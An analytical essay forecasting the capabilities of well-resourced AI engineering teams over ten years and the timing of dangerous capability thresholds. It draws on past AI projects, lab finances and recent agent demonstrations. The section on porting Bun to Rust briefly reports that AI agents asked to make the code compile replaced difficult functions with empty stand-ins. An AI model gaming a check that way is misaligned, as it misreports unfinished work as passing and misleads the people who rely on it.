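# Forecasting what a well-resourced AI engineering team can achieve in ten years, and what that implies for the timing of dangerous capabilities

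## The question and the terms it needs

Many forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the year by which someone, somewhere, will have built a machine with the general abilities of a person. In a narrower kind of forecast, the forecaster assumes one large engineering team with plenty of money and computing power and ten years to work, then estimates how capable that team's systems will become and when they will be able to do serious harm. Teams roughly like this now exist, and some of their contracts run to 2036.

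### A forecast with a condition

Written out, the forecast is a probability:

P(the team has built a system with ability X by year T | inputs I)

The vertical bar means "given that". X is an ability that someone could test, such as breaking into a defended computer network without human help, or completing half of the tasks that take a skilled person a week. T is a year. I stands for the *inputs*, which are the researchers' labour, computing power, data and calendar time that the team uses. For example, the inputs might include 500 researchers and 100,000 rented chips for a year. Inputs are listed by year rather than as one total because a hundred billion dollars will buy different chips in 2034 than it does this year.

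"When will human-level AI arrive?" is a different question. It fixes X at a single level, high and poorly defined, and it counts success by any team in the world. It also leaves the inputs out, so whoever answers it has to guess how much money and computing power the field will get, and then average over the guesses:

P(X by T) = Σ P(X by T | I) × P(I)

The sum runs over the possible schedules of inputs. Averaging over them can hide a large disagreement. In an invented example, one forecaster gives X a 60% chance if spending keeps growing and a 20% chance if it stalls, and thinks the two equally likely. Another gives X a 40% chance either way. Both publish a forecast of 40%, but they disagree about whether spending affects the chance of X, which a government considering a cap on computing power would want to know.

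The words "given that" need care because successful AI teams attract money. The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) describes a cycle in which an AI technique that earns money draws in more investment, because even a small improvement to it is then worth large sums. Revenue at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has since grown from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Learning that a team will have a trillion dollars to spend in 2034 would therefore be evidence that its systems work. For planning, it is better to ask what a team would achieve if somebody gave it the inputs. That estimate should usually be lower than the estimate for a team that had earned them.

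Ten years is an awkward span to forecast. Methods often don't last that long. The 2015 survey named OpenCog and Sigma as examples of general AI architectures, but none of the leading systems of 2026 is based on either. Anthropic did not exist until 2021. A forecaster in 2015 who extrapolated from existing methods and teams could easily have picked the wrong ones. But a decade is also too short to leave to later generations. Anthropic has already promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It expects delivery of more chips between 2028 and 2031.

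### Terms

How much a team gets from its inputs depends partly on *algorithmic efficiency*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it as the inverse of the training compute (the computing power used to train a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Their simplest measure is the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They also cite broader estimates, including one of 3.5 times a year for the whole development process and another of 10 times. The gains implied by those two rates differ by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 36,000 after ten.

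An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If adding one per cent more researchers speeds up progress by 0.4 per cent, the elasticity is 0.4.

*Experimental compute* is the computing power a team uses to test ideas, for example by training twenty small models to compare two ways of filtering its data. It does not include the computing power used for the final training run, which produces the released model, or for serving customers.

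*Serial time* is the calendar time that a chain of steps takes when each step must wait for the one before, however many people work on them. If each of ten month-long experiments depends on the result of the last, the set takes ten months whether five people or five thousand work on it. The Future of Life Institute's contributors wanted to know how different fields respond to more serial time compared with more people. They pointed to the long record of mathematical conjectures. The time these stayed open seemed to follow an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 100 years. On such a distribution, a conjecture that has stood for eighty years is no more likely to be resolved next year than a new one. The record is suggestive, but it can't by itself separate the effect of more time from the effect of more people, because the number of mathematicians changed throughout.

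A *dangerous capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a system could enable severe harm unless safeguards are in place. A company might set one at the point where a model can give a person with no biology training enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. A model can cross such a threshold while being much less capable than a person in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that AI will improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and many parts of mathematics, without matching gains in the wider economy. Finding flaws in software looks like such a task. This is a good reason to forecast each ability separately instead of waiting for one general milestone.

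### Engineering and research

Some of the team's work is engineering, or making known methods work at a larger scale by connecting more chips, cleaning more data and keeping a training run going for months. The rest is research, which means finding new methods. The 2015 survey asked how large a project the implementation would be if the ideas were already known, and how much of the work towards general AI is scientific advance and how much is engineering.

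A workshop on 26 January 2015 produced a related set of research proposals, which the forecasting project AI Impacts published as a *List of multipolar research projects*. Its participants proposed asking AI experts how large a successful project was likely to be, and how much progress would depend on significantly new ideas. They also wanted records of how "lumpy" past progress had been, because large jumps would make a single project more likely to gain a substantial lead. They suggested looking first at ordinary software, to see whether performance improves smoothly, how far ahead the leading team is, and how often the lead changes hands.

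The mix matters because extra money affects the two kinds of work differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that X needs 20,000 person-years of engineering and four research steps, each of which takes a year and must wait for the previous one to finish. A team of 5,000 spends four years on the engineering and four on the research, for a total of eight. If the team quadruples its staff, the engineering takes one year but the research still takes four, so the total falls to five. If all eight years had been engineering, the same hiring would have cut them to two. These numbers are exaggerated, because real projects run the two kinds of work side by side and a larger staff can try more ideas at once. Still, a bigger budget brings forward the end of an engineering project by a roughly predictable amount, while on a research project it improves the odds without making the finish date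 predictable.

The boundary between research and engineering also moves. Once one team has shown that a method works, copying it is mostly engineering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, points out that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Some research also seems to need scale before it produces gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, is 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at frontier scale. If that is right, a team short of chips would miss some of the better methods as well as the larger training runs.

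### How large a well-resourced team is

A *well-resourced team* is an organisation that can hire most of the researchers it wants and buy computing power near the largest scale available at the time. Anthropic is the easiest to measure because it published its accounts in late 2026, before selling shares to the public.

Its staff is smaller than its budget might suggest. Mint gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the latest twelve months, which implies a little over 5,000 employees on total revenue of roughly $35 billion. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of staff growth at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Both estimates, one for 2023–2025 and the other for 2022–2024, are two to three times a year. Researchers make up only part of these totals. Epoch AI examined the laboratories' job postings and found that the increase in openings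 came especially from technical roles that help client companies deploy AI. The laboratories also report their staff counts only sporadically, so research labour is a poorly measured input.

Spending on computing power is clearer and growing faster. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and gives annual growth rates of four times for Anthropic and three times for OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

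Analysts count AI hardware in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the use of between 1 million and 2.5 million of them in late 2025. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips among its businesses. In the third quarter of 2026 one supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed chips, by Epoch AI's count, which is comparable to the whole stock of a leading laboratory a year earlier. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had under half.

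Most research compute goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models. The other 90% went to scaling experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI calculated that share by subtracting its own estimates of what each final run cost from press reports of total spending, and nobody has measured it directly. The 90% also overstates spending on experiments in the strict sense, because it includes generating training data, which does not test an idea. But Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models, so the pattern is probably not unique to OpenAI.

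Running AI agents that do part of the researchers' own work is a newer use of compute that doesn't fit the old categories well. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on its share of research spending. In October, Epoch AI reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

It is less certain that the money can keep pace. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. Against that, Mint counts $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due by 2030. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026)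 uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Revenue growth gives that view some support. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI (2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in the year that a company goes bankrupt if it buys capacity for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold.

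None of these growth rates can hold for a decade. Anthropic's compute bill now runs at about $40 billion a year. If it quadrupled every year, it would exceed the world's 2025 economic output of $118 trillion in the sixth year. OpenAI's bill, tripling every year, would exceed it in the eighth. A staff of 5,000 that doubled every year would pass five million in ten years. Anyone making a ten-year forecast therefore has to decide when growth will slow and how sharply, and that choice probably affects the forecast more than today's figures do.

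### Why the dates matter for safeguards

The 2015 survey also asked how much warning people would have before general AI arrived, which is a practical question for those who build safeguards. A forecast of when AI will cross a dangerous capability threshold gives a range of dates. Work on a safeguard that takes three years to build has to start three years before the earliest date that carries a risk worth guarding against, and that date may come long before the middle of the range. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of crossing by 2030 and even odds by 2035, a safeguard ready in 2035 would be too late if the crossing came earlier. The well-resourced team matters because it will probably cross first, with others not far behind. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to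 seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a safeguard that exists only in the first team's products would have about half a year before the same ability was available without it.

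## Past AI projects that had about ten years and large budgets

Several teams have had about a decade and a large budget to build some form of machine intelligence. A forecaster can treat them as a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases whose success rate can serve as a first estimate of a new project's chances. The seven cases are Japan's Fifth Generation project, the US Strategic Computing Initiative, Cyc, the chess project that became Deep Blue, Google's self-driving cars, DeepMind and OpenAI. None of the seven achieved its broad original aims within ten years, but several produced advances that their founders had not planned.

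### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the late 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a computer that would break with existing designs, and asked JIPDEC, a computing institute, to work out what to build. JIPDEC (1982) described machines that would understand speech and pictures, converse in everyday language, translate, and write programs from a plain description of what the user wanted. The machines were meant to approach human intelligence, and JIPDEC expected them to be widely used in the 1990s.

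*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) describes a narrower engineering target, a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. An inference is a single step of deduction, such as concluding "this is a mammal" from "all whales are mammals" and "this is a whale". The planners scheduled three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the full prototype.

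MITI and its industrial partners set up an institute, ICOT, to do the work. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives the consequences. They designed a new language, KL1, and special computers to run it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

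Japan's Fifth Generation project reached its target speed. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) puts the speed achieved at 150 million inferences a second. Whether the project reached its target number of processors is more debatable. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claims about 1,000 in total, but they were in separate machines, and the larger of the two machines it describes had 512. MITI also added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvement.

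Hardly anyone outside the project used the result. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that the applications never got beyond demonstrations, and that the Japanese computer makers, whose employees staffed the institute, became disenchanted. One reason was the choice of Prolog, a logic language outside the mainstream. Kahaner explains that most of the released software also needed ICOT's own hardware, so MITI paid for a two-year follow-on project to move it to ordinary computers.

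Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, showed that how badly the project failed depends on who is judging. An accountant would compare the results with the 1981 plan, and Bibel thought the team had met all its core milestones. A journalist would compare them with public expectations, which were much higher. An economist would call the project a total failure because its economic impact was probably close to zero. Bibel preferred to compare the world with the project to the world without it, and by that standard he judged it an outstanding success. He admitted that readers might think him biased, because he had shared the project leaders' vision since 1979. Forecasters would most like to have this last comparison, but it requires guessing what Japan's researchers would have done without the project.

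Even the participants gave different accounts of the aim. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whose earlier work had influenced KL1, recalled that the aim was to build integrated hardware and software for the next decade's major computer applications. By that standard, the team missed its goal, because those applications ran on other machines.

### Strategic Computing and Cyc

The American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983. The Department of Defense spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. It was supposed to produce machine intelligence by advancing chips, computer architecture and AI software together. Its planned showpieces included a self-driving land vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. A 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, says the department started the programme partly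 to meet the Japanese challenge.

By 1993 the department had better parallel computers and experimental vehicles that could follow roads, but nothing close to general machine intelligence. The hardware had improved faster than the AI software. Many of the programme's AI systems depended on rules that specialists had written by hand, and these tended to fail in situations the specialists had not foreseen. In the later 1980s new managers moved money from such systems to high-performance computing.

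Cyc relied on hand-written knowledge even more heavily. Douglas Lenat started it in July 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan. He wanted to give a computer common sense by writing down the things that people know but rarely say, for example that someone who has died stays dead. Lenat estimated in 1986 that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected that after about a decade the system would contain enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading.

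Ten years on, people were still entering most of the knowledge by hand, and reading never replaced hand entry as Lenat had hoped it would. The labour eventually passed 1,000 person-years. By the ten-year mark the project was becoming a private company, Cycorp, which did find customers for the software.

### Deep Blue and Google's cars

The chess project started with far less. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a chip that generated chess moves. He and two colleagues used it to build ChipTest, a computer that searched about 50,000 moves a second. In 1988 its successor, Deep Thought, became the first computer to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a regular tournament game. A year later the world champion, Garry Kasparov, easily won both games of a match against it.

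IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989 to build a machine that could beat Kasparov. Their machine, Deep Blue, lost to him 4–2 in February 1996, but won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. By then it had 480 special chess chips and searched about 200 million positions a second. This was roughly 4,000 times as many as ChipTest, equivalent to doubling every year for twelve years.

Google began its self-driving car project in January 2009. The company's founders set the engineers an early test of driving 100,000 miles on public roads, plus ten difficult 100-mile routes without human intervention. The engineers passed it in under two years. In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of the founders, said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years.

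Google's self-driving car project, by then a separate company called Waymo, put cars with nobody at the wheel on Arizona roads in 2017. In January 2019, ten years after the project started, Waymo was selling rides to a few hundred people in the suburbs of Phoenix, usually with a safety driver on board. It opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. By June 2026 it had 3,871 robotaxis in ten US metropolitan areas and was giving 500,000 paid rides a week. The engineers had quickly got the cars to handle ordinary driving, but they needed years more to deal with rare situations and to gather enough evidence that the cars were safe.

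### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems, but gave no public date for achieving this. Google bought the company in 2014 and paid for its rapid growth. DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million for 2019.

DeepMind's researchers started with games. One of their programs learned to play several Atari video games from the screen image, and AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In late 2020, their AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, which solved much of a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. The founders' stated goal was to solve intelligence, not protein structure, and DeepMind had not reached it.

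OpenAI departed further from its original plans. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, and its founders said it would not need to make money. In 2016 they listed technical goals, including a household robot, an agent with a useful understanding of language and a single agent that could play many games. OpenAI never produced the robot and later closed its robotics team. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted.

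OpenAI succeeded with language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. It released ChatGPT, a chat program built on these models, in November 2022, and by late 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. By then the company had achieved the language goal on its 2016 list and far more, but it had not built artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

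| Project | Stated aim | People and money | Promised date | After ten years | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (1982) | Computers that converse, learn and infer; a 1,000-processor prototype | About 100 engineers; $417 million | 1992 | Target speed reached; applications only as demonstrations | Special hardware and an unusual language, while ordinary computers improved |
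| Strategic Computing (1983) | Machine intelligence for military use | Many contractors; $1 billion | 1993 | Road-following vehicles and faster computers | AI software lagged behind hardware |
| Cyc (1984) | Enough common sense to learn by reading | Dozens of staff; probably tens of millions of dollars | Mid-1990s | A large hand-written store of knowledge | People had to write the rules |
| Deep Blue (1985) | A machine that beats the world chess champion | A handful of engineers; no reliable public total | None | Grandmaster strength | Search was still too slow |
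| Google's cars (2009) | Self-driving cars for the public | $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015; 2,500 staff in 2025 | 2017 | A small service near Phoenix | Rare situations and proof of safety |
| DeepMind (2010) | General intelligence | About 1,000 staff by 2020; hundreds of millions of pounds a year | None | Game-playing systems and AlphaFold 2 | No known method for the full aim |
| OpenAI (2015) | Advanced AI that benefits everyone | $1 billion pledged, then tens of billions invested; thousands of staff | None | ChatGPT, but no household robot or general intelligence | No known method for the full aim |

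### What separates the cases

A measurable goal seems to be part of the answer. Everyone could see whether Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, while the managers of Strategic Computing had no clear way to tell when they had achieved "machine intelligence". The Fifth Generation engineers reached their numerical target, but inferences per second were a poor proxy for software that customers would buy. Google's early road test had the same weakness, because a car could pass it years before the company was ready to run a taxi service.

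DeepMind seems to have done well without a measurable overall goal, but its researchers worked through a series of smaller goals that were measurable. They used game scores and Go matches, and they tested AlphaFold in a contest where entrants predict protein shapes that the organisers have not yet published. So it may be enough for the intermediate goals to be measurable, provided that success at them is also useful for something else.

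A project also has a better chance if the standard it has to beat stays fixed. Kasparov's strength changed little between 1989 and 1997, while the machine's speed doubled every year. The Fifth Generation engineers, by contrast, were competing with ordinary microprocessors, which kept getting faster. Bibel conceded that by the time a specialised machine is ready, general-purpose ones may have improved enough to cancel its advantage, but he still expected specialised machines to win in the end. Deep Blue is evidence that they sometimes do, since its custom chips were a large part of its strength.

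The projects also differed in whether their methods improved with more computing power. Deep Blue's did, and so did the learning methods at DeepMind and OpenAI. Faster computers did little for Cyc, because people still had to write the rules. The Fifth Generation project complicates this comparison. According to ICOT, the project's theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. That is 86% of the largest possible gain, so the method used extra hardware very well.

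However, the extra hardware only made the programs faster, and the project did not lack speed. A logic program that runs 220 times faster still derives its conclusions from the same facts and rules. A language model, by contrast, learns facts and skills that nobody programmed into it when it trains on more text with more computing power. In chess, speed itself usually improves play, because a faster program can look further ahead. It therefore helps to ask which abilities a new project would improve by adding computing power, and not just whether its programs would run faster.

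Simulation helped with games because a chess or Go program can easily play millions of games against itself under exactly the same rules as the real game. Simulation helped Waymo less. By 2019 its cars had covered more than 10 billion simulated miles, but the company still had only a small service. A simulator can't reliably include situations that its programmers haven't thought of, and those were the ones that worried the engineers. Simulation also doesn't explain the success of AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT, because neither depended mainly on it. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 known protein structures, and OpenAI trained its models on existing text. Like the game-playing programs, both projects had an easy way to check whether an answer was right, at least during training.

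Freedom to change the goal is the hardest explanation to judge. OpenAI might have produced much less if it had kept its staff on household robots. The Fifth Generation's managers planned in detail one stage at a time, as ICOT describes, but stayed with logic programming throughout. Bibel praised them for keeping their long-range goals for so long. The New York Times article that Watkins reproduces called the same persistence a liability because the computer industry had moved in another direction.

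Other teams succeeded through persistence, though. The chess engineers pursued one goal for years and achieved it. Google's engineers kept working towards cars that need no driver, and such cars now run at scale. Strategic Computing changed direction and never produced its intelligent machines. A team that is free to change its goal can also claim success more easily, because it can adopt whatever is already working as the goal.

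These seven projects don't settle which of the five explanations matters most. If each explanation has a yes-or-no answer for each project, there are 32 possible combinations, and seven projects can cover at most seven of them. The three projects that relied most on hand-written rules also all began between 1982 and 1984, when computing power cost vastly more than it did in 2015. No budget would have let a researcher train a large language model in 1984, so some of what looks like a better choice of method may just be the result of starting later.

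### Counting the successes

By the strictest measure, meeting the broad original aim within ten years of starting, none of the seven projects succeeded. The chess team took twelve years, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in its twelfth year.

Three defensible changes would together raise the share of successes to 3 out of 7, or 43%. The Fifth Generation project counts as a success if its aim was the planned inference speed. Deep Blue counts if the project is dated from 1989, when IBM hired Hsu and Campbell, because the win then comes in the eighth year. Google's project counts if its aim was the first road test.

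Success can also be defined as achieving, within ten years, any result that specialists at the start would have thought worth a ten-year project, whether or not the team had planned it. DeepMind and OpenAI clearly qualify. The chess team and Google probably do too, since the chess machine was beating grandmasters within a few years and Google had cars driving on public roads with nobody at the wheel. That makes 4 out of 7, or 57%. A generous judge might add the Fifth Generation's parallel computers and Strategic Computing's road-following vehicles, which would leave out only Cyc and bring the count to 6 out of 7, or 86%.

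The same seven histories give anything from 0% to 86%. The low end is a better starting point for judging a company's promise of a particular product by a particular date. The high end is more relevant to dangerous abilities, because an ability can do harm even if nobody set out to build it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to continue text, and people soon found that it could also write simple computer programs. A forecaster who had looked only at OpenAI's 2016 goals, such as a household robot, would have had little reason to expect an AI programmer from the company.

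The ten-year cut-off matters less for safeguards than for scoring forecasts. Deep Blue missed it by two years. Waymo's service was tiny at ten years and large by the seventeenth. A dangerous capability that arrives two years late gives people two more years to prepare, but they still need the safeguard.

### How far seven cases can be trusted

Seven projects is a very small sample. If each had an independent 35% chance of meeting its original aim within ten years, the probability that all seven would miss is 0.65⁷, or about 5%. So even a record of no successes wouldn't rule out a true success rate as high as one in three.

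The projects weren't independent. The Fifth Generation project helped to prompt both Strategic Computing and the consortium that housed Cyc. All three relied on hand-written facts and rules, and they ran into some of the same problems. It would be fairer to count them as one and a half or two failures than as three. The self-driving projects were also linked. The Defense Department paid for much of the American research on automated vehicles in the decades before Google's project, including a 2005 desert race that a Stanford University team won. That team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started the Google project. Anyone who judged the department's early work after ten years would have missed that later benefit.

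The list is also a biased sample, because people remember projects that succeeded and a few that failed spectacularly. Suppose, for example, that 100 long AI projects start and 20 produce a major advance. If people later remember 15 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, the success rate on their list will be 65% (15 of 23), although the true rate is 20%.

Real examples of less famous projects are easy to find. Vicarious, founded in the same year as DeepMind, also aimed to build human-level AI. It raised large sums, produced no advance comparable to AlphaFold, and became part of a robotics business owned by Google's parent company in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi company Cruise and stopped funding the service in December 2024, about eleven years after Cruise began. Cruise had much the same aim as Waymo and used many similar methods. If the table listed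 Cruise instead of Waymo, self-driving cars would look like a much worse investment.

The bias can also leave out successes. Before the Fifth Generation project, MITI spent about 22 billion yen over ten years on pattern recognition, including the recognition of Japanese characters. This earlier project seems to have improved the technical abilities of the companies that took part. It is much less famous than its successor, perhaps because it did not alarm other countries. Adding obscure projects to the list would therefore not necessarily lower the success rate, but nobody has a complete list to check.

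The difference in budgets is a more serious problem for a forecast about today's teams. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, which equals the Fifth Generation project's entire eleven-year budget about every four days, or in less than two weeks after allowing for inflation. Most of the older projects were not well-resourced in the sense this forecast needs. Lenat couldn't buy computing power near the largest scale available, and Hsu began as a student with a chip design.

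DeepMind under Google and OpenAI after 2019 are the closest matches. Both used methods that improved with computing power, and both could attract a large share of the researchers they wanted. A forecaster can reasonably conclude from them that a team of this kind may produce something important that it did not plan. But they can't show how often that happens, because there are only two of them and they were chosen largely because they did so well.

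## What single demonstrations show and fail to show

A *demonstration* is a single published success of an AI system. The team that built the system usually chooses which success to publish. Demonstrations are more recent evidence than the record of any ten-year project, but they are easier to misread. When a team publishes software written by its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer), readers learn that the task was possible for that team, with that set-up, at that cost. They don't learn how often the agents would fail at the same task, what it would cost someone else, or which other tasks the agents could do. They often can't tell how much of the work people did, and they have little idea when to expect the next success of the same size.

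### AlphaGo

In October 2015 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion. Some experts had thought such a win was at least ten years away, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought the result was less sudden than it looked. His *AlphaGo and AI Progress* appeared in March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. He pointed out that DeepMind had used far more hardware than earlier Go programmers. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), while Crazy Stone used no GPUs. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, another leading program.

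With more hardware, AlphaGo's Elo rating rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. A player rated 800 points higher than an opponent should win about 99 games in 100.

Brundage also wanted to account for the size of the team and the data it had. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook, and a large collection of human games to learn from. Other programs were improving quickly too. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, a forecast Brundage judged to be off by one year. He conceded that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the trend for small teams. But forecasters should have expected some gain from the extra people, data and hardware, and hardly anyone had tried to model how much.

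Hardware explained only part of AlphaGo's success. Brundage noted that AlphaGo's neural networks beat all existing programs even without searching ahead, which those programs relied on. AlphaGo then beat Lee 4–1. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. It ran on one machine with four specialised chips and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Brundage had said in advance that success through self-play alone should raise people's estimates of these methods. He was probably right that money and hardware explained much of the 2015 result, but a forecaster who considered only those factors would have underestimated progress over the next two years.

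### Two large software projects

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. The job covered 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

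Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude and then tried the method on three files. Then up to 64 copies of an unreleased Claude model worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others checked it for mistakes. Sumner watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point the copies interfered with each other's unsaved work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the difficult functions with empty stand-ins.

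The port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges outside developers. That cost excludes Sumner's time and the work he did after adopting the new code. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. By July, users and developers had found 19 features that the port had broken, and the team had fixed them all.

Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks on each operating system, and the new version passed them all before Sumner adopted it. Anthropic has shipped the new version inside its coding tool since June. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of the tool, which supports that claim.

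In the second project, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler from scratch. A compiler is a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they worked for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long, could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

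The agents had no internet access and chose their own next steps, but Carlini put most of his effort into building tests for them. When they first tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He solved this by using GCC, an established free compiler, to compile most of Linux and the new compiler to compile the rest, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. A team building the first program of its kind would have no finished one to compare it with.

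The compiler also produced less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation switched off. It needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the agents' code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features often broke old ones.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He thought AI was taking over translation and rewriting work, which made design and judgement more important for people.

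### Tasks with easy checks

In both projects the agents could quickly and easily check whether a change had worked. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks this explains much of their success. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which gives his estimates as of March 2026, describes how agents write a set of tests, change the program, run the tests and try again. A bad decision usually wastes only some time, because the next round of tests exposes it. Without such tests, agents often fail to notice their mistakes.

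Easy checking also helps AI companies during training, because they can grade millions of attempts automatically. But Greenblatt believes it matters more that an agent can check its own work during the task.

He tried his own set-up on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders, the agents seemed to complete between 3 and 12 months of useful work on each. On one project they matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but their version had bugs and missing features. He does not name the projects, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

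Greenblatt estimated that agents could complete half of the software tasks of this kind that take people somewhere between a month and several years. For 90% reliability, he would expect the tasks to be far shorter. He also excluded tasks that need new ideas. Much AI research falls outside his category because testing an idea often requires expensive experiments.

### One model with two scores

A result can also depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

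With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations so that it could still use earlier work. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

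ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Many reports compared scores from one with scores from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage did this, setting Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a thirteenfold increase, but the increase was about eightfold when both models used the same harness.

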